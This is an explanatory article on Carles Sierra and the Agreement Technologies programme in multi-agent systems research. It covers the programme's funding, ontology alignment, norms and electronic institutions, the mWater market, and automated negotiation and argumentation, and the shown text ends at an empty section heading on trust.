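# Carles Sierra and the Agreement Technologies research programme

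## How the programme began and what it proposed

Agreement Technologies is a research programme in computer science on software that makes agreements with other software, usually on behalf of people. It took shape in Spain in 2007 under Carles Sierra of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA), which is near Barcelona and belongs to the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC). A European network then widened the programme and summed up its work in *Agreement Technologies* (2013), edited by Sascha Ossowski of Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid. In the foreword, Michael Wooldridge, who coined the name, describes the field as the study of computer systems that can make agreements for their users or owners when the participants differ in what they want and in what they believe. Programs that serve different people have to bargain, whereas those that one company writes for one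 purpose can follow a common plan.

Such programs are agents, which in this field means that they pursue goals on their own, here usually for a person or an organisation. Suppose Marta is moving house and leaves it to her agent to hire a van. The agent looks up hire firms and asks for prices, and the firms' own agents answer. Different companies wrote these agents at different times. Firms may connect or withdraw their agents at any time, and nobody can tell all the agents what to do. Marta's agent is working in an open system, meaning that agents from different parties may enter and leave it and its designer does not control them.

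Sierra and Ossowski wrote the volume's first chapter with Vicente Botti of the Universitat Politècnica de València. They take their criteria for an agent from a 1995 paper by Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings. An agent works mostly without direct human intervention (autonomy), deals with other agents and people when it judges this useful (social ability), notices changes around it and reacts in time (responsiveness), and takes the initiative towards its goals (proactiveness). Marta's agent would qualify if it chose the firm itself, negotiated with the firm's agent, noticed that the firm had run out of vans and looked for another firm before she asked. They concede that the field has no settled border between an agent and an ordinary program. They require only that a fairly complex program, one that can reason, learn or plan, guides the interaction.

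### From a conversation to a funded programme

Wooldridge first used the phrase "agreement technologies" in conversations at the 2004 edition of AAMAS, the leading conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. The Web Intelligence Consortium's *Invited Speakers* (2005) lists a keynote under that title by Jennings, then at the University of Southampton, who used it again for a three-page conference paper, *Agreement Technologies* (2007). Later that year Sierra divided the subject into five areas of work: semantics, norms, organisations, negotiation and trust. Ossowski's preface to the 2013 volume credits him with being "among the first to give shape to the field". That wording is probably right, because the idea was circulating among people who knew one another. Sierra had chaired the programme of the 2004 conference, and in 2001 he, Jennings and Wooldridge had published an article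 on automated negotiation with three other colleagues.

Sierra had come to the subject largely through auctions. He took his doctorate in Barcelona in 1989 and at first worked on expert systems and reasoning under uncertainty. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2022), he then led FishMarket, an electronic auction house that his group developed between 1995 and 2000. It ran Dutch auctions, in which the price starts high and falls until a buyer stops it, and the group developed techniques to keep these auctions fair when bidding takes place in real time. From the mid-1990s he also promoted electronic institutions, software environments that fix the roles, permitted messages and obligations of the agents inside them. From 1997 he designed methods for automated negotiation, to which he later added the exchange of arguments, and from about 2005 he worked on models of trust. He had therefore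 already worked on four of the five areas of 2007, and the fifth, semantics, was the field of his IIIA colleague Marco Schorlemmer. This may partly explain the choice of areas.

Consolider, a Spanish government research scheme, funded a joint project called Agreement Technologies (CSD2007-0022). It ran from October 2007 to December 2013, with Sierra as principal investigator, based at the IIIA. Botti was another of its three main researchers. Ossowski was very likely the third, since he acknowledges the same grant and the project held its industry days in Madrid, Valencia and Barcelona, the home cities of the three men's groups.

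A year later the programme gained a European research network, Action IC0801 of COST (European Cooperation in Science and Technology). "Action" is COST's term for such a network. COST pays for the networking, while national funds pay for the research, and COST says its contribution is less than 1% of the value of the projects it connects. It therefore described the aim of this Action as coordinating national efforts.

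Ossowski, who chaired the Action, reported its finances in an Oxford talk, *Agreement Technologies* (2013). The Action involved 25 countries and had 433,281 euros for 193 working-group members between October 2008 and October 2012. That comes to about 560 euros per member per year, enough for a trip to a workshop. Half of the budget went on meetings, 28% on research visits, 7% on training and most of the rest on administration. The Action paid for 94 visits, compared with the 15 expected in the founding agreement. Most were by early-career researchers, and the average visit lasted a month.

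Sierra supplied much of the plan and led the Spanish project, but others did most of the work of running the European network. The Action organised its five working groups around the areas he had named, he co-edited its book, and he acknowledged its support alongside the Spanish grant in his own work. Ossowski chaired the Action. Sierra mentions no office in it in his biographical note, though several of his co-editors do in theirs, including Estefanía Argente and Marco Colombetti for the group on organisations and Sanjay Modgil and Francesca Toni for the one on argumentation and negotiation.

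### Agreeing first and acting afterwards

Sierra, Botti and Ossowski explain the programme's central idea most clearly in *Agreement Computing* (2011), a five-page position paper that they expanded for the first chapter of the 2013 volume. They begin with ordinary programming, which they think has always depended on agreements, even if nobody calls them that. A programmer who writes a loop relies on what the designers of the language decided a loop should do. The programmer and designers share this meaning without needing to talk. It is settled before the program exists and stays the same while the program runs.

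Large software projects need more deliberate agreements. Project leaders and programmers write down what each component takes in, what it returns and how it behaves. For example, a pricing component might receive a date and a postcode and return a sum in euros within two seconds. The programmers build to this specification, and the team later verifies the product against it. People can argue about the terms during design, but the terms are fixed once the system runs.

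Nobody could have written such a specification in Marta's case. Her agent's programmer did not know which hire firms it would meet, and some of them did not exist yet. Even a complete description of a firm's agent would soon have gone out of date, because these programs adapt, and one that quotes 60 euros at noon may follow another pricing rule by the evening. Ossowski and colleagues make both points about open systems in general. Components meet others that their programmers never heard of, and they cannot rely on a full description of components whose behaviour changes as they run. Normally a programmer can work out what a whole system will do from what each part does and how the parts connect. This is not possible with agents from outside, because they are black boxes whose behaviour can be observed but whose inner workings are hidden.

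The industry could instead agree on a standard and require every firm to follow it. Engineers were trying something similar at the time, with common formats for describing web services and chaining them into larger processes. Sierra and colleagues object that these approaches assume a static environment and leave someone outside the components to decide the order of the steps. A good standard form might be enough for van hire, but the objection is stronger where the partners, services and rules all change too quickly for any standards body to keep up.

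Their own answer is that the programs should write the agreement themselves while they run. They define an agreement as an explicit description of how two independent pieces of code will work together, and it is those two pieces of code that generate it. The description can cover several matters at once:

- what the data that they exchange mean;
- which messages they send in which order, and what happens when something goes wrong;
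- limits on the work, such as a deadline or a required accuracy;
- properties that the exchanged values must have.

Every interaction then has two phases. The agents first produce an agreement, or select a ready-made one, and afterwards carry it out. If they keep dealing with each other, they can revise it. The authors apply the same description to web services, computers in a file-sharing network and machines that pool their processing power. They say that all of these first settle how to interact and then interact, though the agreement often stays implicit.

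Botti Navarro's invited talk *Agents and Agreement Technologies* (2010) described the same scheme from a programmer's side, under the name "call by agreement". The name echoes "call by value" and "call by reference", the textbook terms for two ways of passing data to a procedure. In ordinary code, one component calls another, which then runs. In call by agreement, the agents interact within a normative context, meaning the rules in force. They first agree on an action within those rules, and only then does one program call the other to perform it. The site where Marta's agent is shopping might cap deposits at 200 euros and require firms to confirm within an hour. Under those rules, her agent and the firm's agent agree on a large van for 70 euros, ready at nine. Her agent then places the booking, and the firm's agent executes it.

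Botti takes the rules as given when the bargaining starts, whereas Sierra and colleagues treat the choice of norms as something the agents must also agree on. This leads to a regress, since agents need rules to negotiate about rules. In practice, somebody has to set the first rules by hand, as the designer of an electronic institution does.

To detect when an agent departs from an agreement it signed, the authors propose agreement-checking, an analysis at run time of whether a particular interaction between two agents satisfies their agreement. They compare it to type-checking in programming languages, which sort data into types such as numbers and text. A type-checker makes sure that the values in a call to a procedure are of the type the procedure expects, so that a square-root routine does not receive text. The authors want agreements to play the same part for whole interactions.

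The comparison is helpful, but it makes the task look easier than it is. A type-checker works from declarations that a programmer wrote, and in many languages it rejects a faulty program before the program runs. An agreement-checker has to work from terms that two agents have just drawn up, and it can test some of those terms only after the event. Nobody knows whether the van is ready at nine until nine, and by then the checker can report a breach but not prevent it.

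In COST's description of the programme, an agent may choose whether to fulfil an agreement, although it should do so when the agreement obliges it to. Sierra and colleagues add that a self-interested agent may break its word if it stands to gain. Where the other side's code can be inspected, they see proof-carrying code as a remedy, in which a program comes with a formal proof that it behaves as promised and the receiver verifies the proof. The hire firm's agent, however, runs on the firm's own computers, and Marta's agent never receives the code. They wrote that nobody had yet found a definitive solution for cases like this, and said so again in 2013.

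*Agreement Computing* sets a research agenda and does not report a result. It presents each of its five areas as a group of unsolved problems, and contains no programming language, algorithm or experiment.

### The 2013 volume and how the five areas fit together

The book that followed came out in January 2013, with 37 chapters in seven parts and more than 90 contributors. Sierra was one of Ossowski's 15 co-editors. He co-wrote the first chapter, as well as one on trust with John Debenham of the University of Technology, Sydney, and one on software for business collaborations. The opening part discusses what an agreement is, the next five each cover one of the five areas, and the last describes applications. Coverage is uneven, with seven chapters each on norms and trust but only two on argumentation and negotiation combined, one of them very long.

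Two of the opening chapters, by scholars from outside computing, discuss what agreement is. Pompeu Casanovas, a legal scholar in Barcelona, points out that Roman law enforced an agreement only if it fitted a recognised form of contract or pact. Fabio Paglieri, a cognitive scientist in Rome, separates *being in* agreement from *having* an agreement. Two firms that both believe Saturday will be busy are in agreement, but they owe each other nothing as a result. The programme is mostly about having agreements, where the parties have committed themselves to something. Paglieri also holds that some disagreement is desirable even in a well-ordered society, which is a useful caution for researchers who count agreement as success.

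Ossowski, Sierra and Botti arrange the five areas as a tower in which each level supplies something the levels above it need. In their description, the lower levels define a space of possible agreements and narrow it until the agents can pick one.

Semantics is at the bottom, because agents that mean different things by their words cannot agree on anything. If "large van" means twelve cubic metres to Marta's agent and eight to the firm's, they have agreed on a price but not on the size of the van. Norms come next and rule out some agreements that the agents could otherwise reach, such as one with a deposit of 500 euros. Organisations narrow the choice further by assigning roles and relations of authority. For example, only an agent in the role of insurer might be allowed to sell cover for the van. The agents then settle on one of the remaining agreements through argumentation and negotiation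 (the 2011 paper calls this area just negotiation). Trust, at the top, is a judgement about whom to deal with next time, based on past agreements and how the parties carried them out. A firm that was two hours late in March may have to offer Marta's agent a better price in June.

Results also pass back down the tower. If the records show that firms routinely return deposits late, whoever sets the rules has a reason to tighten them. In his Oxford talk, Ossowski pointed to a trade-off between the two levels: the more norms a system can enforce, the less its agents need to rely on trust, but enforcement takes resources. The designer of an open system has to decide how much to enforce.

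## Setting the rules: shared meaning, norms and organisations

Rules depend on shared meaning, the lowest level of the tower. A cap on deposits, for example, works only if every agent means the same thing by "deposit".

### Agreeing on what words mean

An agent's ontology is its set of concepts and the relations between them. *Communicating Open Systems* (2012), which Sierra co-wrote with d'Inverno, Luck and others, gives a very simple one for a fish market, in which cod is a kind of fish and a price links a type of fish to a sum of money. Two companies that write their ontologies separately will rarely choose the same concepts and relations.

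Suppose Marta's agent asks for a van for one day, starting at nine on Saturday. In its ontology, a day lasts 24 hours. The hire firm's ontology has two concepts, "day hire", which ends when the office closes at six, and "24-hour hire". The firm's agent quotes 70 euros for day hire and Marta's agent accepts. When Marta brings the van back on Sunday morning, the firm charges her for being late, although each agent followed the agreement as its own ontology defined it.

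Ontology alignment fixes this by listing correspondences between the two sets of concepts. The list might pair Marta's "day" with the firm's "24-hour hire" and record that her "van" covers everything the firm calls a "box van". Software can propose such pairs by comparing names, but here that would produce the wrong pair.

The agents can also negotiate the alignment. The firm's agent proposes that "day" means "day hire", because the words match. Marta's agent objects that its day lasts 24 hours but day hire lasts nine, and proposes "24-hour hire" instead. The firm's agent has no objection, so they adopt that pair and bargain over the right price. In *Agreement Technologies*, Cássia Trojahn and George Vouros cover several ways of settling such disputes. In some, the agents argue over each correspondence and settle it by the strength of the arguments or by a vote. Others treat the whole alignment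 as an optimisation problem, in which the software looks for the set of correspondences that best fits a list of constraints.

All this depends on what the ontologies contain. If the firm's ontology did not record when day hire ends, Marta's agent would have nothing to object to. Scale is another difficulty. Sierra and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the web's ontologies were too large and numerous to align by hand, and that no automatic method yet worked at that scale.

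### Rules that an agent can break

Norms come in three basic kinds. An obligation requires an agent to do something, such as return a deposit within a week. A prohibition forbids an action, such as asking for more than 200 euros. A permission allows an action, such as cancelling without charge until the day before.

d'Inverno and colleagues report three arguments for letting software agents break rules, even though programmers could write agents that never do. The first is that human law allows for violations, and agent systems may have to take over some of its functions. The second is that an agent may sometimes serve the common goal better by breaking a norm. The third is that autonomy is pointless if an agent cannot choose to disobey. The third argument is the weakest, since a chess player has plenty of choice without ever making an illegal move. The second is stronger, because nobody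 can write rules in advance that fit every case.

A designer can make violations of a rule impossible, which researchers call regimentation, or allow them and punish them. In *Modeling Agent Institutions*, another chapter of the 2013 volume, Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues think that electronic markets may need full regimentation and that conflict resolution may not. The choice also depends on what the software controls, since it can refuse a message that asks for a deposit of 500 euros but cannot stop a firm from handing over a dirty van.

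A violation can be punished only if someone notices it. If the system detects every violation and a single authority enforces the norms, each norm can include a second clause that applies when an agent breaks the first. For example, an agent must return a deposit within a week or pay 10% more. If some violations go undetected, d'Inverno and colleagues say, the system needs agents that act as police, and perhaps a procedure for deciding who was to blame.

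Fornara and colleagues distinguish material sanctions, such as fines, from social ones, which damage an agent's reputation. Fines are probably better where agents cannot use information about reputation, but heavier fines make every contract riskier to sign and may put honest agents off. The Porto members of the team therefore built and tested a model that adjusts its sanctions to deter violations without scaring agents away from contracts. The same group borrowed "default rules" from contract law, which are background norms that apply unless the parties agree otherwise. Default rules also ease the problem that agents need rules before they can negotiate rules, since two agents can start from the defaults and bargain only over what they want to change.

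### Inside an electronic institution

Fornara and colleagues say bluntly that an institution is about what can be done and an organisation is about who does it. An electronic institution is software that sets out what can be done. d'Inverno and colleagues specified one in full in a notation based on set theory, with the Spanish fish auction as their main example.

The design starts with roles, because nobody knows in advance which agents will turn up. The fish market has seven roles, including buyer, seller, auctioneer and accountant. Each role can carry attributes that the institution may read and change, such as a buyer's credit. Some roles exclude each other, so an auctioneer cannot also buy. A newcomer is a guest until the institution has checked its credentials for the role it wants.

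Agents interact in scenes, which define the states a conversation can be in and the permitted moves between them. Most moves are messages. For each message, the designer specifies which role may send it, what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. A set period of silence can also count as a move, so that an inactive agent does not hold up the others.

The auction scene admits one auctioneer and up to 100 buyers. Suppose the auctioneer offers a box of cod at 60 euros. If 200 milliseconds pass without a bid, the price falls by a fixed step, say 2 euros, and the auctioneer calls again. A buyer with 50 euros of credit bids at 48. The software checks the condition

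credit ≥ current price,

which holds, since 50 ≥ 48. The auctioneer declares the sale, and the software applies the update

credit := credit − current price,

which leaves the buyer with 2 euros. It also adds a percentage of the price to the auctioneer's takings. Had the buyer had only 40 euros, the software would have discarded the bid and the auction would have gone on. If the price reaches the seller's reserve without a valid bid, the auctioneer withdraws the box.

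Paths connect the scenes into a network, and they too carry conditions. Two paths lead out of the auction for a buyer, one to the accountant's office and one to the exit. The path to the exit has the condition

purchases = ∅,

meaning that the buyer's list of purchases is empty. Our buyer has a box of cod on its list, so only the way to the accountant is open. This is how something an agent does in one scene creates an obligation in another. The model contains no explicit language of obligations, and the duty to settle consists of a closed door. The door guarantees that no buyer leaves with an unsettled purchase. It does not guarantee that the buyer ever settles, because the agent could simply stay where it is.

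Paths can also make agents wait for each other. When the supervisor closes the market, the auctioneer, the accountant and two administrators must all reach the same junction before any of them can leave.

In the architecture that d'Inverno and colleagues describe, agents never talk to each other directly. Each has a governor, a piece of the institution's software that handles all the agent's messages and movements. The institution therefore does not need information about how an agent reasons. D'Inverno and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture works only for agents able and willing to accept some governance, and that they had no automatic way to prove that a system designed with their tools satisfies the whole model. Their design program, ISLANDER, checked some of the required properties, and the designer had to check the rest by hand.

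### mWater, a market in water rights

The largest worked example in the 2013 volume's account of markets is mWater, a simulated market in which farmers and other users of a river basin trade water rights. Garrido, Giret and colleagues built it as an electronic institution so that policy-makers could try out rules before enacting them (*mWater, a Case Study for Modeling Virtual Markets*).

Suppose Pilar grows oranges and wants to sell a water right she will not need this summer. Her agent enters as a guest and proves in the entitlement scene that she holds the right, which she may have inherited or received from the authorities. In the next scene, accreditation, the agent registers the right and her details. It can then trade as a water user. It moves to the trading hall, where it can see open trades, current agreements and warnings of drought.

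Pilar's agent asks for a trading table and chooses how to bargain, for example face to face, by Dutch auction or by English auction, in which bids rise. A member of the market's staff opens the table. The table's manager admits only valid traders, runs the bargaining and records the deal. Meanwhile, the agent keeps a copy of itself in the hall so it does not miss other news.

The staff check a deal made at the table against the formal requirements and the basin's water plan. If it passes, Pilar's agent and the buyer's agent sign a contract in the last scene, and the transfer takes effect.

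Other right-holders can still object. A farmer downstream might complain that the buyer takes more water than the contract allows. The parties can negotiate, with or without a mediator, but the result does not bind them. Anyone who remains dissatisfied can go to arbitration, where a jury hears both sides and makes a binding decision.

mWater thus combines both ways of enforcing norms. An agent without accreditation cannot reach a trading table at all, whereas overuse of water comes to light only through a grievance. Botti Navarro, Garrido Tejero and colleagues (2013), in *mWater Analysis*, explain why one method would not do: the rules include national laws, the policies of basin managers and the social norms of local users. Garrido and colleagues build some of these into the scenes and want to write others as explicit statements that agents can reason about before deciding whether to comply.

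Users of the simulator could change the period, the participants and the trading protocols. *mWater prototype review* (Botti Navarro, Garrido Tejero and colleagues, 2013) also lists who may trade, which features of a right can be traded, when trading takes place and how prices form. The simulator recorded the number of signed transfers and conflicts and the volume of water transferred, and estimated trust and user satisfaction. Policy-makers could add their own indicators, such as efficiency of use or social welfare.

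Garrido and colleagues give no figures from any run, so a policy-maker cannot learn from their chapter whether, for example, weekly auctions move more water than private bargaining. They cite an evaluation by experts, who saw the simulator as a promising way to test changes in the law. But some of the simulated traders' decisions were random, and a policy-maker needs to know how real farmers would respond to a new rule. In one display, Garrido and colleagues treat the configuration with the most agreements as the best. The number of agreements is a doubtful measure for a scarce resource, and they say that no single indicator captures good water management.

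### Can agents write the rules themselves?

People designed every scene in mWater by hand. Sierra and colleagues wanted agents to form an organisation themselves when a task required one and to settle its rules on the spot, but in 2011 they called this "an unsolved question".

A year later d'Inverno and colleagues divided the problem into three phases. The agents first find partners, then negotiate the institution that will govern them, and finally run it. Each phase is an institution, so somebody still has to design the first one. Their framework lacked the operations agents would need, such as inviting partners and assembling scenes from a library. They saw some promise in a rival approach by David Robertson and Jarred McGinnis, in which agents pass the protocol along with their messages. These agents can agree on a protocol as they go and need no central control.

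Researchers have since made more progress on generating norms than on generating whole organisations. Javier Morales and colleagues developed IRON, which creates norms while a system is running. In a traffic simulation, it can respond to collisions at a junction by creating a norm for when cars must give way. According to the survey in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), IRON produces norms that do not conflict with each other, keeps those that are effective and necessary, and merges specific norms into general ones to avoid over-regulation.

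Drivers may prefer to break a norm even if it prevents collisions. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem with evolutionary game theory. In its method, successful norms spread through a population of agents and unsuccessful ones die out. Rational agents have reason to follow the norms that remain, so those norms need less policing. The team tested the method in simulated traffic, where everyone wants to avoid a crash. Pilar and her neighbours' interests conflict more, because water that one of them uses is lost to the others.

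In both methods, the software finds the norms and the agents only supply the behaviour. The 2026 survey also mentions a framework that creates norms in response to agents' requests, which is closer to what Sierra and colleagues wanted.

*The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) proves that deriving norms from records of a system's behaviour is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to such a problem, but no known method finds an answer quickly in every large case. Practical systems may still do well on typical cases or settle for a good approximation.

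The 2011 question is therefore only partly answered. Software can now write some of the rules for agents that already share a setting, but a designer still supplies the setting, including the roles and the goal.

### From norms to values

Everyone agrees that collisions are bad, but rules about water or taxes also involve values, such as equality, on which people differ. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) sets out a method for scoring norms by the values they are meant to support. Each value gets a number that reflects how much people prefer it, and the score for a set of norms is the sum of the numbers for the values behind each norm. This score is easy to compute, but every extra norm raises it, even if the norm achieves nothing.

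In 2021, Nieves Montes and Sierra proposed judging norms by their results. Their norms contain adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a water market, one norm might cap each holder's share of the rights at *x* per cent, and another might give *y* per cent of each sale to the smallest farms. The designer also supplies a function *v* that measures how well a state of the world serves the chosen value. If that value is equality, *v* could be high when holdings are similar and low when one farm has nearly everything.

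The computer then simulates the market many times for a given *x* and *y*, applies *v* to the state at the end of each run and takes the average. It repeats this for other settings and looks for the pair with the highest average:

(*x*\*, *y*\*) = the *x* and *y* that maximise the average of *v*(final state).

If a cap of 20% gives an average of 0.6 and a cap of 10% gives 0.8, the search ranks the 10% cap higher. A norm now gets no credit if it changes nothing. Montes and Sierra applied the method to a simulated society that collects taxes, with equality as one of the values. The result is only as good as the simulation and the function *v*. A cap that makes farms equal might also make them all poorer, and the search would account for this only if the designer included prosperity as a second value.

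In *Máquinas que saben lo que importa* ("Machines that know what matters", 2026), Sierra builds the same ideas into the agent. He defines a value as a preference over states of the world. Gender equality, for example, is a preference for a world in which women and men receive the same pay for the same work. A norm puts the value into practice by prescribing what to do, in this case to pay equally. An agent that represents values, norms and behaviour can check whether an action respects a norm, whether it serves a value, and whether the norm and the value favour the same states.

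He calls such agents value-aware, meaning only that an agent has a coherent representation of the value and can express it in terms that people understand. This does not require consciousness, which he thinks AI will not attain. He also dismisses "catastrophist" talk of superintelligence as conceptually weak and possibly self-interested. He takes the risk to depend on machines becoming conscious, but the best-known arguments for it do not require that.

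Sierra's architecture has three layers. The lowest reacts to the surroundings, the middle one deliberates about what to do, and the top one, the reflective layer, holds the values and monitors the other two. The reflective layer can switch connections between the lower modules on or off. For example, if a module in a care robot produces a reply that would embarrass an elderly user, the reflective layer can keep that reply from reaching the speech module without engineers having to rewrite either module.

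Sierra describes this layer as a kind of personal electronic institution. Its values take the place of a designer's goals, and the norms derived from them govern the modules as the fish market's rules govern buyers. Both systems work by opening and closing paths. But the reflective layer is a weaker answer to the problem of open systems, because it belongs to whoever built the agent, whereas a governor in the fish market belongs to the institution and applies the same rules to everyone. Marta's agent cannot check whether the hire firm's agent has a reflective layer, or what values are in it.

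Sierra insists that engineers, in Silicon Valley or anywhere else, must not choose these values alone. The values should come from a social consensus that includes the people who will use the technology and those it will affect. As evidence of how far moral judgements differ, he cites an experiment in which psychopaths in a prison in Lleida were asked whether they would kill a healthy but annoying person whose organs could save five patients. About 65% accepted the killing, whereas most people oppose it. The experiment shows why a designer's own intuitions are a poor guide, but not how a society should reach consensus. Sierra lists how to develop values with communities among the open problems.

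None of his three use cases tests such a process either. With Sony in Paris, his project analysed Twitter posts and placed users on a map of five moral values. Progressives clustered around care and fairness, and conservatives around authority and loyalty. At Ghent University, a robot that runs on language models talks with older people at home and is supposed to respect their dignity and privacy. In two Barcelona hospitals, a "value compass" shows doctors how far each treatment option respects the four standard principles of medical ethics. The values in the Twitter map and the compass came from published theories.

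Sierra regards these systems as proofs of concept that validate his framework. They suggest that engineers can apply the architecture to quite different tasks. But he reports no error rates and no comparison with a system that lacks the reflective layer, so they cannot show that the layer improves behaviour. In all three, the software observes, talks to or advises people, and no agent has to reach an agreement with another agent.

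## Reaching an agreement and judging who will keep it

Agents still have to settle on one agreement within the rules. Sierra and colleagues think that agents whose internal workings are hidden can do so only by negotiating.

In an invented example, Marta wants a reconditioned washing machine for her new flat. Her agent would like to pay 100 euros, will go up to 200, and has ten minutes to make a deal. A dealer's agent would like 240 euros and will go down to 140. Any price between 140 and 200 would suit both sides, but neither agent knows this because each keeps its limits private.

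### How fast to give way

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, gave agents a rule for conceding as time runs out. A buyer's agent calculates

offer = min + a(t) × (max − min),

where

a(t) = k + (1 − k) × (t/tmax)^(1/b).

Here *t* is the time since bargaining began and *tmax* is the deadline. *k* sets the opening offer, and *k* = 0 means starting at the minimum. *b* sets how quickly the offer changes. Since a(t) rises from *k* to 1, the buyer reaches its maximum at the deadline. A seller uses 1 − a(t), so its price falls.

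With *k* = 0, Marta's agent would offer these sums in euros:

| Share of time gone | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 106 | 125 | 150 |
| 50% | 125 | 150 | 171 |
| 75% | 156 | 175 | 187 |
| 100% | 200 | 200 | 200 |

An agent with *b* below 1 gives way late. Negotiators call this style Boulware, after a General Electric executive who made one offer and stuck to it. An agent with *b* above 1 is a conceder.

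Suppose both agents use *b* = 1 and take turns, a minute apart. Marta's agent offers 100, 120, 140 and 160, and the dealer's asks for 230, 210, 190 and 170. At minute eight Marta's agent is about to offer 180. Its rule is to accept any offer better than the one it was going to make, so it takes the machine for 170. With *b* = 0.5 it would have offered only 164 at that point. The dealer's agent, about to ask for 150, would have accepted, saving Marta six euros.

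Holding out can also lose the deal. If both agents use *b* = 0.5 but the dealer's agent has twenty minutes, Marta's agent reaches its limit of 200 at minute ten, just as its time runs out. The dealer's agent refuses because it is about to ask for 210, although it would eventually have gone down to 140.

Faratin and colleagues also designed tactics that respond to factors other than time. With some, an agent concedes more as a resource runs short, for instance when few other sellers are left. With others, it imitates the opponent's last concession. An agent can also combine tactics by taking a weighted average of the prices they produce. If the time-based tactic gives 226 euros, the imitative tactic gives 210, and the first has three times the weight of the second, the agent asks for 222. It can change these weights as the deadline approaches.

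They tested nine kinds of tactic in simulations, bargaining over price alone. Each kind bargained against every other in two hundred random settings with long deadlines and two hundred with short ones. Agents that conceded at a steady pace did best under both. The team had expected Boulware agents to do best under long deadlines, but these agents closed far fewer deals, though they got good prices. The team attributed the failed prediction to the mix of opponents, so the ranking might change with different ones.

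Another surprise was that buyers did better than sellers. This was partly because imitators matched the other side's concessions by percentage. When both sides concede 10%, a buyer at 100 euros moves up by 10 but a seller at 200 moves down by 20. The gap shrank when the team removed the imitators, and it closed when they also chose at random who went first.

### Trading one thing for another

Marta also cares about when the machine comes. The model of 1998 already let an agent score a whole contract by scoring each issue from 0 to 1, multiplying each score by a weight and adding up the results. Say that her agent gives price and delivery equal weight. Its price score falls evenly from 1 at 100 euros to 0 at 200, and its delivery score falls evenly from 1 for tomorrow to 0 for four days later. An offer of 130 euros for delivery in three days then scores

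0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6.

Other contracts have the same score, such as delivery in two days at 155 euros or delivery tomorrow at 180, so each day is worth 25 euros to Marta.

In *Using Similarity Criteria to Make Issue Trade-Offs in Automated Negotiations*, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (2002) used this fact to find better deals. Among the contracts that keep its own score the same, their agent looks for the one most similar to the other side's last offer. If the dealer's agent has asked for 185 euros with delivery tomorrow, Marta's agent answers with 180 and delivery tomorrow. The dealer's van is passing her street tomorrow anyway, so he earns 50 euros more than under her first proposal and she is no worse off.

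Marta's agent treated similarity to the dealer's offer as a sign of what he wanted, so it did not need to know about the van. This guess can be wrong if the dealer's agent opens with unimportant demands in order to give them up later.

### When there are too many deals to list

A contract with ten issues and ten options for each allows ten billion deals. A program that examined a thousand per second would need almost four months. Even one deal can be hard to value. For example, two hauliers who consider swapping deliveries have to plan new routes before they know what the swap would save.

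Sierra and Dave de Jonge, who worked with him at the IIIA, published a method for such cases, NB³, in 2015. It adapts branch and bound, a standard search technique. The program builds a tree of possible deals in which each branch adds one commitment, such as "the other firm takes my delivery in Girona". For each branch, it estimates the best result each party could still get. If a haulier drives 300 kilometres today and a branch would leave her driving at least 320 whatever else the parties agreed, the program can drop that branch and every deal that extends it.

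NB³ searches and negotiates at the same time, because good proposals are useless if they arrive after the deadline. It adjusts two targets over time, one for its own benefit and one for what it leaves to the others. De Jonge and Sierra tested it on travelling salesmen who could exchange some of the cities on their routes. Each salesman wanted a short route, and there was no mediator. The agents shortened their routes significantly, and the method scaled well to larger problems.

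The board game Diplomacy is a harder test. Seven players fight over pre-First World War Europe, and a player needs 18 of the 34 supply centres to win. The players talk, then write their orders in secret and reveal them together, so the value of a promise to support an attack depends on what everyone else does that turn.

De Jonge and Sierra's *D-Brane* (2017) describes a program for this game that keeps its negotiation algorithm separate from its playing strategy, so that researchers can replace one without changing the other. The program won the first international Computer Diplomacy Challenge. It also strongly outplayed several earlier programs even with negotiation switched off, which is a success for its strategy but little evidence of the value of its bargaining. De Jonge later helped run Diplomacy contests for negotiating programs in 2017 and 2018, and no entrant did significantly better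 than a program that never negotiated.

Language models changed this. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games. By 2025 general-purpose models could play the full game, including its negotiations, without special training.

### What a reason adds to an offer

In the methods described so far, agents exchange only offers, and their limits and preferences stay fixed. Argumentation lets one agent give the other a reason to change them.

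Suppose the dealer's agent adds 40 euros to the price because two people will have to carry the machine up to the fourth floor. Marta's agent might get the charge down to 20 by trading offers. But the building has a lift, and once her agent points this out, the dealer's agent drops the charge because it has no basis.

Much of the work on argumentation in *Agreement Technologies* builds on a theory that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. It treats a debate as a set of arguments, some of which attack others:

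- A: the charge is due, because two people must carry the machine upstairs.
- B: nobody has to carry it, because there is a lift. B attacks A.
- C: the lift is out of order until Friday. C attacks B.

An agent accepts the arguments that no other argument attacks, rejects the arguments that those attack, and repeats this with the rest. If A and B are the only arguments, it accepts B and rejects A. If the dealer's agent adds C, it accepts C, rejects B and has to accept A again. Marta's agent could then ask for delivery on Saturday, when the lift works. Exchanging offers alone would probably not have led to this request, since neither agent would have known that the day affected the charge.

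The procedure determines which arguments survive, but not whether there is a lift. An agent can easily send a false reason, and the driver would find out only at the door. Andrew Koster, Jordi Sabater-Mir and Schorlemmer therefore connect arguments with trust in the agents that put them forward.

Paglieri raises a more basic objection, doubting that agreement holds society together. People often interact well without it, as two strangers do when they step around each other on a pavement. Too much stress on agreement also hides the good that conflict can do. He describes agreements as the grease of society, not its glue, because they smooth dealings between people who already have their own motives to interact.

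His distinction between being in agreement and having an agreement helps the programme with the first point. The strangers on the pavement are at most in agreement, but Marta needs to have an agreement, because she will stay at home tomorrow relying on the dealer's promise. The programme can limit its claims to cases like hers.

The programme only partly answers the second point. Its agents may refuse a deal, and they cannot begin argumentation until they disagree. But in its methods, disagreement is a stage to get through. In the 1998 simulations, an agent that walked away scored zero, the same as one that settled at its own limit, so refusing could never be the best result. Outside a simulation, refusing can be the best result, for example when customers who reject a high price force a dealer to lower it for everyone.

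### Trust after the delivery

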